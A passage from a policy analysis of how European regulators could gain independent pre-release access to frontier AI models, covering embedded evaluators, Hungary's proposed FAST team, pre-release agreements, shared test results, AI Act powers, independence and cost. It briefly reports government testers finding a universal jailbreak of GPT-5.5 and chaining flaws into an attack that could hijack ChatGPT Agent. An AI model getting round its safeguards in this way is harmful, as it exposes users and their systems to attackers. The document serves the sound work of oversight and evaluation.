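More access would not have solved every problem. When METR and another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, their researchers had six days on site and far more material than they could read. Mother Jones reported that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missing key details. A permanent team would have more time, but it would also have new records to review every day.

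### What embedded evaluators could give European regulators

Embedded evaluation addresses delay and outdated versions better than the other proposals. Evaluators who already have accounts, computers and security approval don't have to negotiate access when a new model appears. With a similar arrangement that covered new versions, ENISA could have moved from Mythos 5 to version 5.1 without a separate agreement.

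The terms of each agreement determine how narrow its scope is. METR's work at Anthropic covers risks, incidents and company practices, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. All of these agreements depend on the company's consent, and no European body is known to be a party to any of them.

The AI Office could benefit from Transluce's findings. Transluce will give them, complete and unredacted, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask OpenAI for that version if it needs it to assess compliance. OpenAI might object to handing over the parts about internal-only models, which the Act may not cover, but the Hugging Face break-in suggests that those parts may be the most valuable.

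If the AI Office asks for evaluators' reports too often, a company may come to expect that every candid report will reach its regulator, and so invite fewer evaluators or give them narrower questions. The office could reduce this risk by asking all the leading companies for the same reports. A company would then gain nothing by keeping evaluators out, and might have to explain why it had no report to send.

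### Hungary's Frontier AI Safety Team

Hungary's government doubts that voluntary arrangements are enough. In October 2026, it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) made up of EU experts. Its members could join a company's work during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop the development of a model they considered dangerous, according to the Hungarian news site 444. Hungary wanted independent evaluators to be mandatory in frontier laboratories, Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reported.

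The paper proposed evaluators with advance security clearance and a network of national contact points the team could call if a provider lost control of a model, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

In theory, FAST would address all four faults of the 2026 arrangements. Its experts would arrive before release, see each version during development, assess risks other than hacking, and not need an invitation. Press accounts omit details that would determine whether this worked, including how many experts the team would have, what level of risk would justify a stop, and whether a company could appeal.

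The power to stop a model is also the part of the proposal most likely to go wrong. If ten companies each released four safe models a year, and the team's tests raised a false alarm for 5 percent of them, the team would wrongly stop two models a year on average. If each stop expired after two weeks unless the Commission confirmed it, such mistakes would do less harm, and the team would still have time to act against a model that was already behaving dangerously.

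### How governments and the Commission have responded

Hungary's call for action has had more support than its plan for a team. At a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December, several countries asked for closer international cooperation on AI safety. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, wanted the EU to initiate an international agreement. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, rejected the idea that AI safety is other regions' business and said Europe should help create the framework. Estonia's Liisa-Ly Pakosta called for a global understanding of risks such as autonomous weapons.

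Other ministers had different priorities. Poland's Dariusz Standerski emphasised investment and automated responses to cyberattacks, while Germany's Karsten Wildberger said Europe needed to catch up in developing advanced models, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Virkkunen spoke about coordination between governments and industry on cybersecurity. Press accounts of the meeting do not report any of them endorsing FAST, and the Commission does not appear to have published a reply to the proposal.

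The Commission has preferred cooperation so far. In September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on model evaluation and to invite the main frontier laboratories for talks (Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026)). Its own scientific and ethics advisers went further in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, which recommends that Europe expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it.

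The American government has also relied on companies' promises. In September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR reported it as a sign that the government would not regulate for now. A European requirement for evaluators would therefore put heavier duties on American companies than their own government does.

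### Agreements signed before release

A less ambitious option is for the AI Office or ENISA to agree in advance with each company on how to test its future models. OpenAI has had voluntary agreements of this kind with the British and American institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can act on a user's behalf. CAISI later found two flaws in the released product and combined them with an attack on the agent itself. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using.

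Testers with early access may not see the version the company releases. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the model's safeguards for a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Even six more hours of testing would have been a useful check.

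An agreement for the AI Office should cover the final configuration as well as earlier versions. It could provide access at least 20 business days before release, include every later version from the same pre-training run, and let the office share results with ENISA and national authorities. These terms would address delays, outdated versions and much of the narrow scope of access. Access would still depend on the developer's consent, as UK AISI found when Anthropic refused it access to Mythos 5.1.

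In return, a company that signs knows roughly when tests will take place and what they will involve, whereas a formal access decision could arrive during a launch. The Commission might also make some of the company's promises binding under Article 93, but that article covers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, so a promise of access alone might not qualify.

The evaluation capacity that the Commission plans for 2027 may be meant for testing models before release. The security blog Breached.company says it will assess the cybersecurity of advanced models before they enter the market. Until a court settles whether the Commission's powers apply before release, such assessments will be much easier to arrange by agreement with developers.

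### Sharing tests and recognising results

European bodies could obtain evidence sooner by using tests that other governments have already run. The EU and France belong to an international network of government testers, along with the UK, the US, Canada, Japan and four other countries. If five institutes each tested ten models for five kinds of risk, they would carry out 250 assessments. Dividing the work would reduce that to 50, or 60 if they repeated ten to check one another's work.

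The saving depends on whether one institute can understand another's results. Christoph proposes a standard summary that records the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator could then decide whether the work met its own requirements. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), adds that evaluators should explain why they designed a test and in which contexts the results apply. For instance, a test of whether a model can help a trained chemist may provide little evidence of whether it can help an amateur.

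A template that is too rigid could leave out whatever was unusual about a test. Participants in discussions described by the AI Security Institute had not settled how flexible templates should be, or how much to share about methods that could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. A sensible compromise would be a short common summary, with sensitive details available only to officials with clearance.

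Recognition should cover measurements but not the conclusions drawn from them. For example, the AI Office could accept a British finding that a model completed six of ten simulated attacks without accepting a British judgement that the risk was tolerable.

Shared testing would help most with delay and narrow scope. It would also spread any mistake in the original test, and results for an older version of a model would still be outdated. Companies could still block sharing through their contracts with the institute that did the test. European officials can ask the UK and other partners to negotiate permission to share results with the AI Office before they accept a model for testing.

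### What present law allows

The AI Act already permits more than the Commission has tried. The main gaps concern permanent access and decisions made during training.

| Measure | Position under present law | What would need to change |
|---|---|---|
| Request an embedded evaluator's full report | Allowed under Article 91 if necessary to assess compliance | Nothing |
| Send experts into a company for one evaluation | Allowed under Article 92, and Regulation 2026/1755 permits employee-level access | Nothing for models on the EU market |
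| Agree on access before release | Allowed with the company's consent | Nothing |
| Expect embedded evaluators from companies that sign the Code | The Code requires outside evaluators in some cases, but not a permanent presence | A revision of the Code, which would bind only signatories |
| Put permanent evaluators in every frontier company | No clear power | New legislation |
| Prevent a model's release | Possible through interim measures, though industry disputes their legality | Legislation to remove the doubt |
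| Stop training | No clear power | New legislation |
| Use another government's results | Allowed as evidence | Probably new EU rules if the AI Office had to accept them |

A series of access decisions could come close to permanent access, but the Commission would have to justify each one separately. A company could fairly complain if the Commission kept renewing the same decision without a new question to answer. Permanent evaluators need a law that sets out their duties, their independence and the company's right to object.

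Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. UK AISI isn't a regulator, so to share material with UK AISI, the Commission might have to send it through a British authority that is, or obtain the company's consent.

New legislation could take less time than the original Act, which took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The 2026 amendments took about eight months, but if METR's trend continued, the length of task that AI models can complete would more than quadruple in those eight months. Pre-release agreements and requests for existing reports are worth pursuing immediately, whatever happens to Hungary's proposal.

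### Independence, secrecy and cost

Evaluators who spend months inside a company may adopt its view of its problems. Financial ties can make this worse. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. They also warn about evaluators who own shares in AI companies or later take jobs there.

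METR offers some evidence that evaluators can work closely with a company and still criticise it. It accepts no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, and relies on donors and public bodies such as UK AISI. In May 2026, after reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey that showed little about the overall risk. METR wrote this before its team moved into Anthropic's offices, so its next reports will be a better test of whether it remains as critical when working more closely with the company.

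Some evaluators lack donor funding like METR's. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to embed evaluators, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. A pool would at least separate the payment from the choice of evaluator. If every frontier company paid into a fund and the AI Office assigned the evaluators, an evaluator would not lose its next contract over a harsh report. Rotating evaluators and barring them from immediately joining the company they evaluated would help too, though both measures would reduce the already small number of available specialists.

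Companies mainly fear that evaluators will pass secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* reported that companies and evaluators had discussed letting employees watch embedded teams at work and barring individuals from working at two laboratories at once. The second restriction seems reasonable, but an observer would discourage employees from speaking frankly. Anthropic's approach is better on this point because METR's embedded team keeps its work separate even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

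A European government team would also raise concerns about espionage. Tanács said in Qubit's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) that Hungary's talks with American AI companies would be difficult because foreigners believed Russian intelligence had moved freely through the country's systems for 16 years. Companies could raise the same objection to Hungarian members of FAST. Advance clearance would partly address this, but the companies would have to trust the national authorities that granted it.

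The cost would be manageable for companies but substantial for the AI Office. Six evaluators at each of ten companies would make a team of 60, larger than the office's present safety unit. At an assumed €250,000 per person per year, including overheads, the team would cost €15 million a year, or €1.5 million per company. The AI Office's main testing tender comes to about €3 million a year. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each.

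Earlier access could shorten the wait before a release. If an eight-week assessment starts when the model is finished, it delays the launch by eight weeks. If evaluators do six weeks of the work during training, the delay falls to two. They can't do all of it in advance, because late changes to the model or its safeguards may alter the results. A company whose rival skips the final two weeks will still be tempted to skip them, which is a good argument for applying the same rule to all the leading companies.

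National sovereignty is the hardest objection to overcome. The EU can make testing a condition of selling a model in Europe, but it can't send inspectors into a Californian office without the company's cooperation, or stop training there on its own authority. The American government could also forbid a company to show inspectors a model, as its export controls effectively did in June. FAST, the team Tanács proposes, would therefore need American consent to do its most important work, which makes the international agreement he calls for a central part of the proposal.
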